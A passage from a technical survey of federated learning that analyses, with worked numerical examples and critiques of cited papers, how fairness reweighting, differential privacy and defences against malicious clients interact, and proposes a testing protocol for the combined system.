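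The conflict gets much worse as q grows, because an unusual client's message is 4^q times as long as a common client's. A bound that preserves the reweighting must therefore be 16 times as high as one that suits the common clients for q = 2, and 1,024 times as high for q = 5. Adaptive clipping would set the bound too low here. Only two of the nine messages are long, fewer than half, so the bound would shrink to the common clients' 0.5 or less.

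A designer who wants both fairness and differential privacy has to build the clipping step around the fairness weights. *FedFDP* (Ling, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clipping technique that takes fairness into account when it limits the gradients.

### Reweighting after the noise

The server can also leave the updates alone until they arrive. Each client clips its ordinary update, adds noise and sends it, and the server applies the fairness weights to what it receives. Clipping then no longer interferes, because all nine updates have length 1. The weighted average, however, is noisier than a plain one. If every client's noise has variance σ² and the weights wₖ add up to 1, the noise in the average has variance

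σ² · Σₖ wₖ².

Reweighting puts more of the weight on fewer clients, so less of the noise cancels in the average. With nine equal weights, the variance of the averaged noise is 0.111σ². With q = 1, each common client has weight 0.5/7.5 and each unusual client has weight 2/7.5, which raises the variance to 0.173σ², or 1.56 times as much. With q = 2 the factor is 3.1. With q = 5 it is 4.5, about the same as if only the two unusual clients had taken part.

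The server also needs the clients' losses, which depend on private data. Clients can add noise to these too, but user-level privacy requires so much noise that the losses become useless. If clients cap their losses at 2 and protect each report with ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 19.4. A common client with a loss of 0.5 would then report a higher number than an unusual client with a loss of 2 in 48% of cases.

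Item-level privacy needs far less noise here, because one record among m can change the average loss by at most 2/m. A client with 1,000 records needs noise of 0.02. The Swiss hospital in Malkani's heart data has 30 training patients and would need noise of 0.65, which is more than a common client's loss. Small clients would therefore get the least reliable fairness weights, and reporting uses up more of the privacy budget in every round.

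### Noise compared with encryption

*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares how fairness methods work under different kinds of privacy protection. The protections are noise added by the clients, noise added by the server, homomorphic encryption (which lets the server add up encrypted updates) and secure computation on shares of the updates. The fairness methods include q-FedAvg, which is federated averaging with q-weights; q-MAML, which uses the same weights to train a model that clients can quickly adapt; and Ditto, which gives every client a personal model as well as the shared one.

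They had 50 clients, five of which took part in each of 20 rounds. The data were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and credit card transactions. The next table shows how unequal the clients' losses were, measured by variance, under q-FedAvg with three values of q. Wasif and colleagues give ε = 8 for the runs with noise in an earlier version of the paper.

| Data | Protection | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 10 |
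|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar clients | Server noise | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| | Encryption | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| | Secure computation | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| MNIST, different clients | Server noise | 0.063 | 0.164 | 0.093 |
| | Encryption | 0.079 | 0.091 | 0.003 |
| | Secure computation | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Fashion-MNIST, similar clients | Server noise | 27.25 | 11.50 | 5.46 |
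| | Client noise | 0.447 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| | Encryption | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.00004 |

On MNIST, a high q made the losses more equal under encryption and secure computation but less equal under server noise, which is the kind of failure the calculation above predicts. Fashion-MNIST fits this pattern less well, since reweighting reduced the variance under every kind of protection. With server noise, though, the Fashion-MNIST model was right only about a third of the time, and its losses stayed very uneven.

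Wasif and colleagues conclude that encryption and secure computation strike a better balance than differential privacy, though both need more computation (two to three times more for encryption). Only differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals, so the comparison is not quite like for like. In their test of whether an attacker can recognise training records (a higher score means more leakage), the MNIST models with similar clients scored 0.35 to 0.41 under server noise and 0.52 to 0.60 under the two cryptographic methods. These scores are useful only for comparison, because the paper's printed formula cannot give a result above 0.5, yet its tables include scores as high as 0.94.

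In the differentially private versions, each client also sends the server a number calculated from its loss and the length of its update, which the server uses to scale the step. The published algorithm has no clipping step and adds no noise to this number, so the stated ε does not cover everything the server receives.

They also varied ε from 2 to 8, with clients adding the noise and q = 1. Their MNIST results contradict their conclusion that looser privacy makes the model fairer. When clients held different data, the variance of the losses rose as ε increased, from 0.015 to 0.073 with q-FedAvg and from 0.013 to 0.082 with q-MAML, and the attacker's score also rose. On Fashion-MNIST with similar clients, the variance with q-FedAvg did fall, from 0.006 to 0.002.

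Stricter privacy may have evened out the MNIST losses by making the model equally poor for everyone. Zhao and colleagues warn of the same effect in their own data, where the methods with the most equal rates of positive predictions between men and women were often less accurate. The variance of losses is therefore a poor measure of fairness unless it is reported with accuracy.

Wasif and colleagues praise Ditto's consistency, but they compare it only between similar and different clients and do not name a privacy mechanism. Their results therefore do not settle whether personal models help under privacy noise.

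### The cost of a fair threshold

Group fairness raises a different problem, because measuring how the model treats each group requires private data. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, worked out how protecting that data affects the classifier. In their setting, several institutions hold records from the same population, and each sends a single summary protected by item-level differential privacy. They seek the lowest possible error for a classifier whose rates of positive predictions in two groups differ by at most α.

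Without privacy, the best such classifier estimates each person's probability of a positive label and uses a different threshold for each group. Suppose group 1 makes up 30% of the population. The thresholds are

1/2 + τ/(2 · 0.3) for group 1 and 1/2 − τ/(2 · 0.7) for group 0,

where τ is the smallest shift that brings the gap within α. For τ = 0.06, they are 60% and about 46%.

The private version estimates the probabilities from noisy summaries and then has to find τ. If it counted the people above each candidate value separately, one person's record could change hundreds of counts. Xue and Yu instead repeatedly halve the range of values and have each institution count the people in each interval. Halving down to 1,024 intervals gives ten levels, and each person falls into one interval per level, so one record changes only ten counts. The number of people above any value is a sum of at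 most ten noisy counts.

The extra error, compared with the best fair classifier, splits into four parts. The table gives the order of each part for S institutions with N records each, leaving out constants and logarithms. It assumes two input features and a moderate case of the smoothness conditions (β = γ = 1). The last two columns are for ten institutions with 1,000 records each.

| Source of the extra error | Order | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
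|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to classify | (SN)^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Privacy while learning to classify | (SN²ε²)^(−1/3) | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Finding the fair threshold | (SN)^(−1) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Privacy while finding the threshold | (SN²ε²)^(−1) | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |

In this example, privacy adds far more error to the classifier than to the fairness step, because a threshold is a single number, while the classifier has to learn a probability for every combination of features. If the best classifier already keeps the gap within α, the two fairness rows disappear.

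The table doesn't show how much a fairness requirement alone raises the error. In the simulations, the best unrestricted classifier had an error of 10.6% and a gap of 56 percentage points between the groups, and requiring a small gap raised the error noticeably. The private classifiers kept the gap below its target in the simulations and on census and law school data.

Because of the N² term, the privacy part of the classification error grows when the same records are spread over more institutions. At ε = 1, it is about 0.002 if one institution holds 10,000 records and 0.01 if 100 institutions hold 100 each. Xue and Yu divided 7,200 simulated records among one to five servers and also found that the error rose with the number of servers.

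These results are encouraging for groups, but they provide little evidence about unusual clients because the theory assumes that all institutions draw their records from the same distribution. It also assumes that each group makes up more than some fixed share of the population. The noise in a group's rate of positive predictions grows as the group gets smaller. With ε = 0.5, it is about 0.5 percentage points for a group of 2,000 people and 48 percentage points for a group of 20.

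### Hiding who belongs to which group

FedPF, the algorithm in *Accurate Target Privacy Preserving Federated Learning Balancing Fairness and Utility* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), protects only the sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex or age group. It treats training as a game in which the clients minimize the model's error plus a penalty for unequal treatment, and the server raises the penalty as long as the gap between groups exceeds a tolerance. Before training on a batch, each client randomly changes some of the group labels.

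With two groups and ε = 1, a randomised group label is correct with probability 73%. Each apparent group is therefore a mixture of both, so a true gap of 10 percentage points between equally large groups appears as 4.6 points. If the tolerance is 5 points, the server would not correct the gap. With ε = 0.1, the same gap appears as 0.5 points. The server could divide the observed gap by the known shrinkage, but at ε = 0.1 this also multiplies chance fluctuations by 20.

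Sun and colleagues ran experiments with five clients and three datasets, on income, credit card defaults and criminal records. With privacy switched off, the strictest fairness setting reduced discrimination by 29 to 43%. With both privacy and the fairness penalty on, the loss was lowest at a medium ε, whereas without the penalty it fell as ε grew.

This is the clearest sign in these studies that privacy noise can help a fair model, but the explanation is uncertain. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise in loss at high ε to overfitting and cite their error bound. But ε appears in that bound only in a term that shrinks as ε grows, so the bound cannot explain the rise. Perhaps accurate group labels make the fairness penalty constrain the model more, reducing its accuracy. Noise would then lower the loss by allowing some unfairness. FedPF also protects only the group labels, so its ε does not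 measure privacy for the rest of a client's data.

There is a little more evidence that noise can help badly served groups. On Fashion-MNIST, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst class sometimes fell when they relaxed the privacy budget. They attribute this to training concentrating on the majority when there is less noise.

### Unequal privacy risk

Privacy can also be unfairly distributed. A user-level ε sets the same upper limit on leakage for every client, but actual leakage varies below that limit. *FinP* (Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki, 2026) studies an attack in which the server tries to identify which client a known record came from by calculating the record's loss under each client's model and picking the client with the lowest loss.

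If three clients have similar data, a record from one of them might have losses of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.29 under their three models, and an attacker guessing which client it came from would do little better than chance. A wearable device that belongs to someone with a physical disability learns unusual movements. A record from it might have a loss of 0.1 under its own model and 2 under everyone else's, so the attacker can immediately identify its owner. According to the paper, adding the same noise to all updates did not remove this disparity.

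In FinP, the server gives less weight to clients at high risk, and those clients train with an extra penalty that discourages them from memorising their data. FinP estimates how much a client has memorised by measuring how sharply the loss curves around its model. On handwriting, activity and image data, it narrowed the differences in risk between clients by up to 57%, and accuracy stayed within 1.75% of ordinary training. It assumes honest clients and addresses only attacks that exploit memorisation.

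The server's part of FinP works against fairness reweighting. Reweighting gives unusual clients more weight because the model serves them badly, while a rule based on privacy risk would probably give them less because their data make them easy to identify. The penalty against memorising doesn't conflict with reweighting, since it doesn't change a client's weight.

Reducing bias can also directly reduce the privacy risk to minority groups. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit a federated model's bias to make privacy attacks on these groups more likely to succeed. A model that is more accurate for these groups leaves the attacker less bias to exploit, as long as the extra accuracy comes from general patterns and not from memorising the groups' few records.

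## Running all three in one training round

In one training round, a system with all three properties has to reweight clients, clip their updates, add noise, screen out attackers and average what remains. Each step changes the updates that later steps work with, so the result depends on the order of the steps.

### One round with ten clients

This example uses the same ten clients, with q = 1, a clipping bound of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 per parameter (ε = 0.5 for one round). The clients add the noise themselves because they do not trust the server.

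1. Each client multiplies its update by its loss. The seven common clients get 0.5 and the two unusual ones get −2, so the honest messages average −0.06. The attacker chooses +2.
2. Each honest client clips its message to length 1. The unusual clients' messages shrink to −1 and the honest average moves to 0.17, which undoes part of the reweighting. The server cannot check whether the attacker clips.
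3. Each honest client adds noise and sends the result.
4. The server drops the three longest messages, in case there are three attackers.
5. The server averages the other seven and updates the model.

If the server could screen the messages right after step 1, dropping the three longest would again remove both unusual clients along with the attacker. If it dropped only one, it would have to choose among three messages of equal length, and two times out of three it would drop an honest client.

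Once the clients have added noise, the server can hardly identify attackers by message length. An attacker that clips and adds noise like everyone else has one of the three longest messages in about 30% of rounds, the same as if the server dropped three clients at random. The attacker does better by skipping the noise. About half of the honest messages are longer than 6.5, so an attacker that sends exactly +6.5 passes the screening in 91% of rounds. Its message then adds 0.93 to the average of the seven remaining messages, over five times the 0.17 that the honest clients were trying to send. The honest clients' noise partly cancels over many rounds, but the attacker's contribution does not.

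In larger models, length is even less informative. With a million parameters, each noise vector has a length of about 9,700, give or take 7, and an update of length 1 adds only 0.00005 to that.

*Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks* (2022) gives the usual argument that screening by length limits the damage from a malicious message, because the server either drops the message or keeps it only if it is about as long as some honest message. The argument still holds after the clients add noise, but a malicious message can then be about as long as the noise, which is thousands of times the length of an honest update.

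### Other orders

The next table compares five ways to divide the steps between the clients and the server. In all five, the server also has to guess how many messages to drop.

| Clients | Server | What the server must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight, clip, add noise | Screen, average | Nothing more | Screening is close to random |
| Clip, add noise | Reweight, screen, average | Every client's loss | Screening drops the high-loss clients |
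| Clip, add noise | Screen, reweight, average | Every client's loss | Screening is close to random, and attackers can report false losses |
| Reweight | Screen, clip, average, add noise | The exact reweighted updates | Screening can drop high-loss clients |
| Send the plain update and the loss | Screen, reweight, clip, average, add noise | The exact updates and losses | Attackers can report false losses |

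If the server reweights noisy messages and then screens them, it multiplies the noise along with the updates. In the example, the common clients' noise shrinks to 4.85 per parameter and the unusual clients' noise grows to 19.4. With a million parameters, the unusual clients' messages are four times as long as the others in every round, so the server drops them, even though their original updates were not longer than anyone else's.

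A server that clients trust can screen their messages before adding noise, and it should also screen before clipping. Suppose the attacker sends −20 and the server drops one message. If the server screens first, it drops the −20 and the honest average stays at −0.06. If it first clips every message to length 1, the −20 and both −2s become −1, and the server can no longer tell the attacker from the unusual clients.

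Screening by length also needs little extra noise in this order. If the server keeps K messages and then clips each to length C, changing one client's message leaves the others in the same order by length, so at most one message in the kept group changes. The average therefore moves by at most 2C/K, compared with 2C/n for a plain average of n clients. With 1,000 clients, 900 of them kept, C = 2 and ε = 0.5 for the round, the server must add noise with a standard deviation of 0.043. If the clients added their own noise, the noise in the average of 900 messages would have a standard deviation of about 1.3.

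But a trusted server that screens reweighted updates still removes the unusual clients when the attacker matches their length. Screening the plain updates avoids this, because all nine honest updates then have length 1. However, the attacker can still exploit the reweighting. If it sends +1 and reports a loss of 2, the weighted average is 0.16 instead of −0.07. The server's noise must also cover the effect of the losses, which are private data too.

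*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out that privacy limits how far the operator of a federation can examine, test and validate the data, which makes fairness and robustness harder to maintain. The same trade-off appears throughout the table, where screening updates by length is informative only when the server sees the exact updates.

### A system with all three properties

Basharat and colleagues chose the order that requires the least trust. Each client computes the gradient of its reweighted loss, adds Gaussian noise without clipping, and sends the result to the server, which screens and averages the noisy gradients.

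Basharat and colleagues' two-sided norm-based screening drops the shortest messages as well as the longest, because they worry that attackers could bias training with tiny gradients. This is a weak reason, because a message close to zero barely moves an average. If four of 20 messages are zero, the average is a fifth smaller than the average of the other 16 and has the same direction.

Dropping the shortest messages may help for a different reason. Clients that the model already serves well tend to have short gradients, so dropping those gradients shifts weight towards the other clients, which would be a mild form of fairness reweighting.

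In the experiments, four of 20 clients were attackers. One dataset held 4,601 emails, with spam at four clients and ordinary messages at the other 16. The other was MNIST, with each digit at two clients. The rival rules used the same noise and fair objective. The table shows accuracy in percent, followed by its variance across clients, when the attackers sent large random vectors.

| Rule | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
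|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided screening | 92.6 (189) | 92.4 (156) | 92.0 (116) |
| One-sided screening | 92.5 (396) | 92.3 (368) | 89.1 (350) |
| Krum | 90.1 (320) | 89.2 (200) | 75.0 (63) |
| Trimmed mean | 89.0 (359) | 84.1 (276) | 59.0 (240) |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 89.0 (359) | 89.0 (359) | 50.0 (292) |

With two-sided screening, raising q from 0 to 1 cut the variance by 39% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. At q = 0, two-sided screening had less than half the variance of one-sided screening, which suggests that dropping short messages evens out performance by itself.

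Krum has the lowest variance in the table because its model is worse for nearly every client. Its accuracy fell by 15 points as the variance fell. At q = 1, a client one standard deviation below the average gets about 67% accuracy under Krum and 81% under two-sided screening.

The table is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Large random vectors are the easiest attack for a length filter to catch. In the simplest digit classifier, which has 7,850 parameters, the privacy noise in each message would have a length of about 40, and attack vectors with a scale of 100 would be many times longer. Basharat and colleagues also tested attackers that reversed their gradients or trained on reversed labels. Their method again had the highest accuracy, but they give no variances for those attacks. They do not say which dataset the table covers. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean has the same accuracy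 and variance at q = 0 and q = 0.5, which is odd for training with random noise.

### Is it private?

Basharat and colleagues use the standard Gaussian formula from earlier and set σ² to 0.2, but they do not report ε, δ or C. The formula requires C, the most that one record can change a client's message, and nothing enforces that limit without clipping.

The noise could still be enough for a reasonable privacy guarantee. Reaching ε = 0.5 in one round with δ = 0.00001 would require C = 0.046. Each client in the email test has about 150 training emails, so without reweighting, that value of C would hold if no email had a gradient longer than about 3.5. Clipping each email's gradient to that length would have guaranteed this.

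Without clipping, reweighting weakens privacy most for the clients that the model serves worst. The gradient of F² is 2F · ∇F, so at q = 1 a client with a loss of 2 sends a message with four times the norm it has at q = 0. The noise is the same, so the client's ε is about four times as large. The columns of the table also differ in privacy, and the whole training run has a larger ε than any single round.

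### Does the convergence proof cover attackers?

For losses that need not be bowl-shaped, Basharat and colleagues state that the squared length of the fair objective's gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

2L · (H(θ₀) − H(θ*))/T + σ²d/(pM),

where H is the fair objective, θ₀ and θ* are the starting model and the best one, L measures how quickly the gradient can change, d is the number of parameters, M the number of clients and p the share of messages the server keeps. The first part vanishes as training goes on. Without privacy noise the second part is zero, so the model should reach a point where the gradient is zero, whatever the attackers send and however much the clients differ. This contradicts the lower bound by Allouah and colleagues, which contains the term (f/n) · G².

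The statement fails even when nobody attacks. Suppose ten honest clients train one shared parameter. The target is +1 for eight of them and −1 for the other two, and each client's loss is half the squared distance from its target. The average loss is lowest at 0.6. If the server drops the longest and the shortest gradient in each round, it drops one client with each target. Training then stops at 0.75, where the gradient of the average loss over all ten clients is 0.15.

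The error is in the appendix, where the proof carries a term for the bias from attackers through several lines, then omits it from the last one without explanation. A lemma in the main text does include terms for attackers and for client differences, but it counts the noise as σ when the length of a noise vector is about σ√d. With 7,850 parameters, this understates the noise by a factor of about 89. The experiments still count as evidence, but the paper does not prove the guarantees it announces for all three properties.

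Sun and colleagues object that fairness reweighting inflates the lengths that such a filter uses to find attackers. When they removed the class-mixture test from their own filter, FUSE, and kept the length test, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one attack fell from 79% to 37%. So a length test alone is not enough, even without privacy noise.

Noise would also make FUSE less reliable. It tests only the last layer of its CIFAR-10 network, which has 5,130 parameters. With the item-level noise from the earlier example (0.19 per parameter), the noise in that layer would have a norm of about 14, compared with at most 1 for the gradient. About 99% of the squared norm of each honest client's message would then not fit any mixture of classes, so an attacker that skipped the noise would appear more honest than clients that added it.

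### Later systems

Most later systems combine two of the three properties. Xiang et al. and Islamov et al. combine privacy with robustness but have no fairness objective. FUSE combines fairness with robustness but adds no noise for privacy.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) tests a system in which clients clip and add noise, and the server takes a trimmed mean. It does not aim at fairness either, but its results show who loses under this combination. Twenty simulated banks or hospitals classify 12,000 artificial records, about 30% of which belong to the class that matters, such as fraud. Five of the clients reverse their updates and double them. The F1 score in the table combines the share of rare cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and it is 0 for a model that finds none.

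| Method | Accuracy | F1 score for the rarer class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain average | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Noise only | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean only | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Noise and trimmed mean | 65.1% | 0.119 |

Nayak emphasises that the combined method has about four times the F1 score of plain averaging. But it is less accurate than a model that always predicts the common class, which would be right about 70% of the time. Adding noise to the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by 12 points and the F1 score by more than two thirds.

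The privacy is also weaker than it appears. Nayak's approximate formula gives an ε of about 9 for these settings, assuming that a client takes part in one round out of 20. But every client takes part in every round of the algorithm, which raises the formula's result to about 186.

### A personal model for each client

All these systems train one model for everyone, so unusual clients depend on having influence over it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, removed that dependence by giving each client a second model of its own. The federation trains the shared model w as usual. Client k also trains a personal model v, which it never sends, to minimise

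Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w‖².

The first part is the client's loss on its own data, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the shared model. With λ = 0, the client trains alone, and with a very large λ it uses the shared model unchanged.

Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between a single parameter and the client's best value a. The personal model is then

v = (a + λw)/(1 + λ).

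In the ten-client example, a server that takes the median moves the shared parameter to 1, which suits the common clients. With λ = 0.1, unusual clients whose best value is −1 get a personal parameter of −0.82. They no longer need extra weight in the shared model, so they don't have to report losses or send longer messages.

By the same formula, if attackers move the shared parameter by 10, a personal parameter moves by 5 when λ = 1 and by 0.9 when λ = 0.1. Robust rules can still protect the shared model, and they do less harm to unusual clients because those clients can correct the shared model with their own data.

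Li and colleagues worked out the best λ for a simple estimation problem. Each client has m records that vary around its own true value with variance s², and the true values vary between clients with variance τ². If f of n clients are malicious and their values vary with a larger variance τₐ², the best λ is

(s²/m) · n / (n·τ² + f/(n − 1) · (τₐ² − τ²)).

With ten clients, m = 10, s² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the best λ is 1 when nobody attacks. Two attackers with τₐ² = 10 lower it to 0.31. In this problem, the same λ gives both the lowest average error and the most even results across clients, so accuracy, fairness and robustness do not conflict. However, the theory assumes that the attackers' values are erratic, not chosen to do the most damage.

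### How well Ditto worked

Li and colleagues compared Ditto with training one shared model, training a separate model on each client, and TERM, a fairness method that gives more weight to high losses. The table shows the average accuracy of honest clients, with the standard deviation across clients in brackets. In one attack, half of the clients train on wrong labels. In the other, a fifth of the clients send malicious updates, scaled up to dominate the average. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, divided by writer.

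| Data | Method | No attack | Wrong labels | Scaled updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Shared model | 91.1 (8) | 85.5 (10) | 55.1 (13) |
| | Training alone | 87.6 (10) | 87.6 (11) | 87.4 (10) |
| | TERM | 90.9 (7) | 63.7 (13) | 60.1 (12) |
| | Ditto | 94.3 (6) | 93.7 (7) | 90.2 (9) |
| FEMNIST | Shared model | 80.4 (11) | 72.7 (12) | 31.4 (13) |
| | Training alone | 62.8 (15) | 62.7 (14) | 62.0 (14) |
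| | TERM | 80.9 (11) | 56.2 (13) | 29.9 (11) |
| | Ditto | 83.4 (9) | 76.2 (11) | 61.3 (13) |

Ditto was more accurate than the shared model in every column. Its accuracy was also more even, except under scaled updates on FEMNIST, where both had the same spread. TERM did worse than the shared model when clients trained on wrong labels, because it gave those clients more weight for their high losses.

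Under the scaled-update attack on FEMNIST, Ditto did no better than having each client train alone. A personal model can protect a client from a ruined shared model, but it can't replace what the client would have learned from the others. A small client, such as the Swiss hospital in Malkani's audit with 30 training patients, would have little data of its own to learn from.

Adding a defence to Ditto's shared model helped against some attacks. When a tenth of the FEMNIST clients sent scaled updates, clipping raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%. When a fifth of the clients did so, accuracy was 67.2% for Ditto with clipping and 6.1% for clipping without personal models.

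Each client picked λ with its own validation data, but Li and colleagues also assumed that clients know whether an attack is strong, which they might not in a real federation. Clients with fewer than four validation examples used 0.1 under strong attacks and 1 otherwise. Clients must also keep their personal models between rounds, which is easy for hospitals but harder for phones that may take part only once. Personal models address only fairness between clients, not between demographic groups.

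### Personal models under privacy noise

Li and colleagues left privacy to future work but noted that Ditto uses exactly as much of the privacy budget as ordinary training with the same noise and number of rounds, because the personal models never leave the clients.

The noise still reaches the personal models through w. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning*, using DP-Ditto, a version of Ditto in which each client clips its local model and adds noise before sending it. For linear regression, they proved that noise makes losses less even across clients and that, if the clipping bound is small enough, the fairest λ falls as the noise grows.

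In their version, λ runs from 0 (training alone) to 2 (the shared model only). In experiments with 20 clients, the best value was 0.01 at ε = 100 and 0.005 at ε = 10, so clients made almost no use of the shared model. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the shared model worked best with few rounds. After many rounds, the accumulated noise outweighed what clients could learn from one another, and training alone was the most accurate and the fairest. Noise can therefore cancel the benefit of federation for a client with enough data of its own, while a client with little data does poorly whether it trains alone or uses the shared model.

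These results probably understate the noise needed for the stated privacy. Zhao and colleagues also calculate the noise as if each client took part in one round out of 20, although all clients take part in every round. Correcting this in their formula raises ε from 10 to about 45. Their δ of 0.01 is also loose, because a method that published each record with a probability of 1% would satisfy it.

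*One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Lan, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) comes closest to combining all three properties with personal models. Its method, PRoBit+, uses a penalty like Ditto's, and each client sends only one random bit per parameter. If the client's change to a parameter is x, it sends +1 with probability (b + x)/(2b) and −1 otherwise, where b is a bound on the size of x. For example, if b = 0.01 and every client's change is 0.004, each client sends +1 with probability 70%. The server subtracts the share of −1s from the share of +1s and multiplies by b, which gives 0.004 on average.

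A larger b hides more about the client because it brings the probabilities closer to 50%. But it also weakens robustness, because a share β of attackers can shift each parameter by up to 2βb.

Lan and colleagues trained with 10% attackers and ε = 0.1 per round. Adding the privacy requirement lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points and sometimes raised it. The geometric median, without privacy and with full-length messages, was 6 to 35 points more accurate than their method, depending on the attack and dataset.

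The small performance loss from privacy depends on Lan and colleagues' assumption that one record can change a client's update by at most 0.0002, summed over all parameters. Their CIFAR-10 network has about 11 million parameters, so the average change per parameter could be at most 0.00000000002. The method does not enforce this limit, and ε is larger if records have more influence. Even if the assumption holds, simply adding up ε over 300 rounds gives a total of 30.

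PRoBit+ can also adjust b during training. Clients report whether their loss went up or down, and the server follows the majority. Lan and colleagues turned this adjustment off in the tests with attackers, who could have sent false reports. Lan and colleagues give fairness as a reason for using personal models, but they report only average accuracy, not how accuracy varies between clients.

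## Measuring accuracy, fairness and resilience together

Reporting only average accuracy, as Lan and colleagues do, is common. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers that propose defences against malicious clients. Only 4% reported how the model performed for individual clients, and about half gave all clients similar data. Such tests cannot show whether a defence harms clients with unusual data, so a designer who wants all three properties has to test the combined system.

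### A test protocol

1. Write down the threat model: whether clients trust the server with their exact updates, how many clients may be malicious, what those clients can see, and whether ε protects one record or everything a client holds.
2. Set ε and δ for the whole project, including tuning, and work out the noise per round from them. δ should be far below one divided by the number of protected records or clients.
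3. Choose several values each for q, the assumed number of attackers and ε, and train with every combination.
4. Run each combination without an attack and under several attacks, some of them designed against the defence in use. Vary the true number of attackers separately from the assumed one.
5. Score honest clients only. Report average accuracy, the worst client's accuracy and the spread across clients, each with and without attacks. If group fairness matters, measure the gap between groups under attack too, because Kasyap and colleagues widened it without lowering accuracy.

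Four values of q, three assumed numbers of attackers and three values of ε make 36 combinations. Running each without an attack and under five attacks, with ten random seeds, takes 2,160 training runs. Malkani completed 54,214 runs, so this is feasible for small models. For a large model, it is better to test fewer values of each setting than to hold one setting fixed.

How a designer summarises results across attacks also matters. In the CIFAR-10 tests of FUSE, accuracy averaged 80.8% over the seven attacks and 77.7% under the most damaging one. Sun and colleagues instead averaged the lowest accuracy from each training run, which gave 73.9% because the worst attack differed from run to run. This is the figure to report, since an attacker can choose which attack to use. They also stated how many runs finished without collapsing, which matters because leaving collapsed runs out of the average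 makes a defence look better than it is.

### Two sweeps are not a grid

Nayak's simulation of clipping, noise and a trimmed mean shows that a designer who varies one setting at a time can miss how the settings interact. Nayak first raised the noise from 0 to 1.8 times the clipping bound, with 5 of the 20 clients malicious. With little noise, the trimmed mean was clearly more accurate than a noisy plain average. This advantage shrank once ε fell below about 10, because the noise changed the order of the values, which the server uses to choose which ones to trim.

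That threshold is less strict than it sounds. Correcting Nayak's formula for how often clients actually take part raises an ε of 10 to about 200, and even the strongest noise in the sweep gives an ε of about 21. The combined defence therefore lost its advantage long before the noise was strong enough to give meaningful privacy.

The other sweep raised the share of attackers from 0 to 35%. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both stayed close to their attack-free accuracy up to about 20%. At 35%, plain averaging fell to 32% accuracy. The trimmed mean declined more slowly until the attackers' share neared 30%, the share of values the server drops at each end. With 20 clients, the server drops six values at each end, so a seventh attacker's value can remain in the average.

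Nayak did not vary noise and attackers together, so the simulation does not measure how many attackers the system withstands at a given ε. Results from Guerraoui and colleagues suggest that this number depends on ε. In their Fashion-MNIST tests with batches of 1,000, ε hardly affected accuracy without an attack but affected it much more under a strong one. A designer who varied ε only without attackers would conclude that privacy has almost no effect on accuracy.

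### Reading a front with three axes

A setting is on the Pareto front if no other setting is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A designer can discard any setting that is not on the front. The table applies this to Malkani's skin-lesion data, without added privacy noise. Scores are accuracy in percent, averaged over lesion types. The last column also averages over several attacks and over which of the six centres is the attacker.

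| Rule | Average, no attack | Worst centre, no attack | Worst honest centre, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 54.8 | 48.8 | 39.5 |
| Weighted centred clipping | 54.6 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 49.4 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Weighted Multi-Krum | 52.7 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| Weighted trimmed mean | 48.8 | 42.4 | 44.6 |
| Median, equal weights | 44.3 | 37.1 | 39.2 |

The first three rules are on the Pareto front. Weighted centred clipping is at least as good as weighted Multi-Krum in every column, and centred clipping with equal weights beats both the weighted trimmed mean and the median.

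Weighted centred clipping does badly when the largest centre attacks, although the last column, an average over possible attackers, makes it look like the best compromise. Its average accuracy falls by about 32 points, to 23%, whereas with equal weights it falls by 13 points, to 36%. Averaging over attackers makes sense only if each is equally likely to be malicious and the designer can accept the worst case.

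Each extra measure leaves more settings on the front. If 36 settings had unrelated scores, about four would be on it with two measures, ten with three and 16 with four. Being on a front with many measures is therefore weak evidence that a setting is good. It helps to set minimum values for some measures and optimise the rest. For instance, if the centres insist on at least 43% for the worst centre without an attack, the first three rules qualify, and centred clipping with equal weights is the best of them under attack. This approach works especially well for privacy, because clients agree to an ε before training. Comparing the fronts for different values of ε then shows how much stricter privacy worsens the other measures.

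Merging the measures into one score would hide such choices. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) scored how much each client contributed to the model's performance, fairness, reliability and resilience. It found no correlation between the scores, and clients that helped performance could harm fairness.

### Attacks that test nothing

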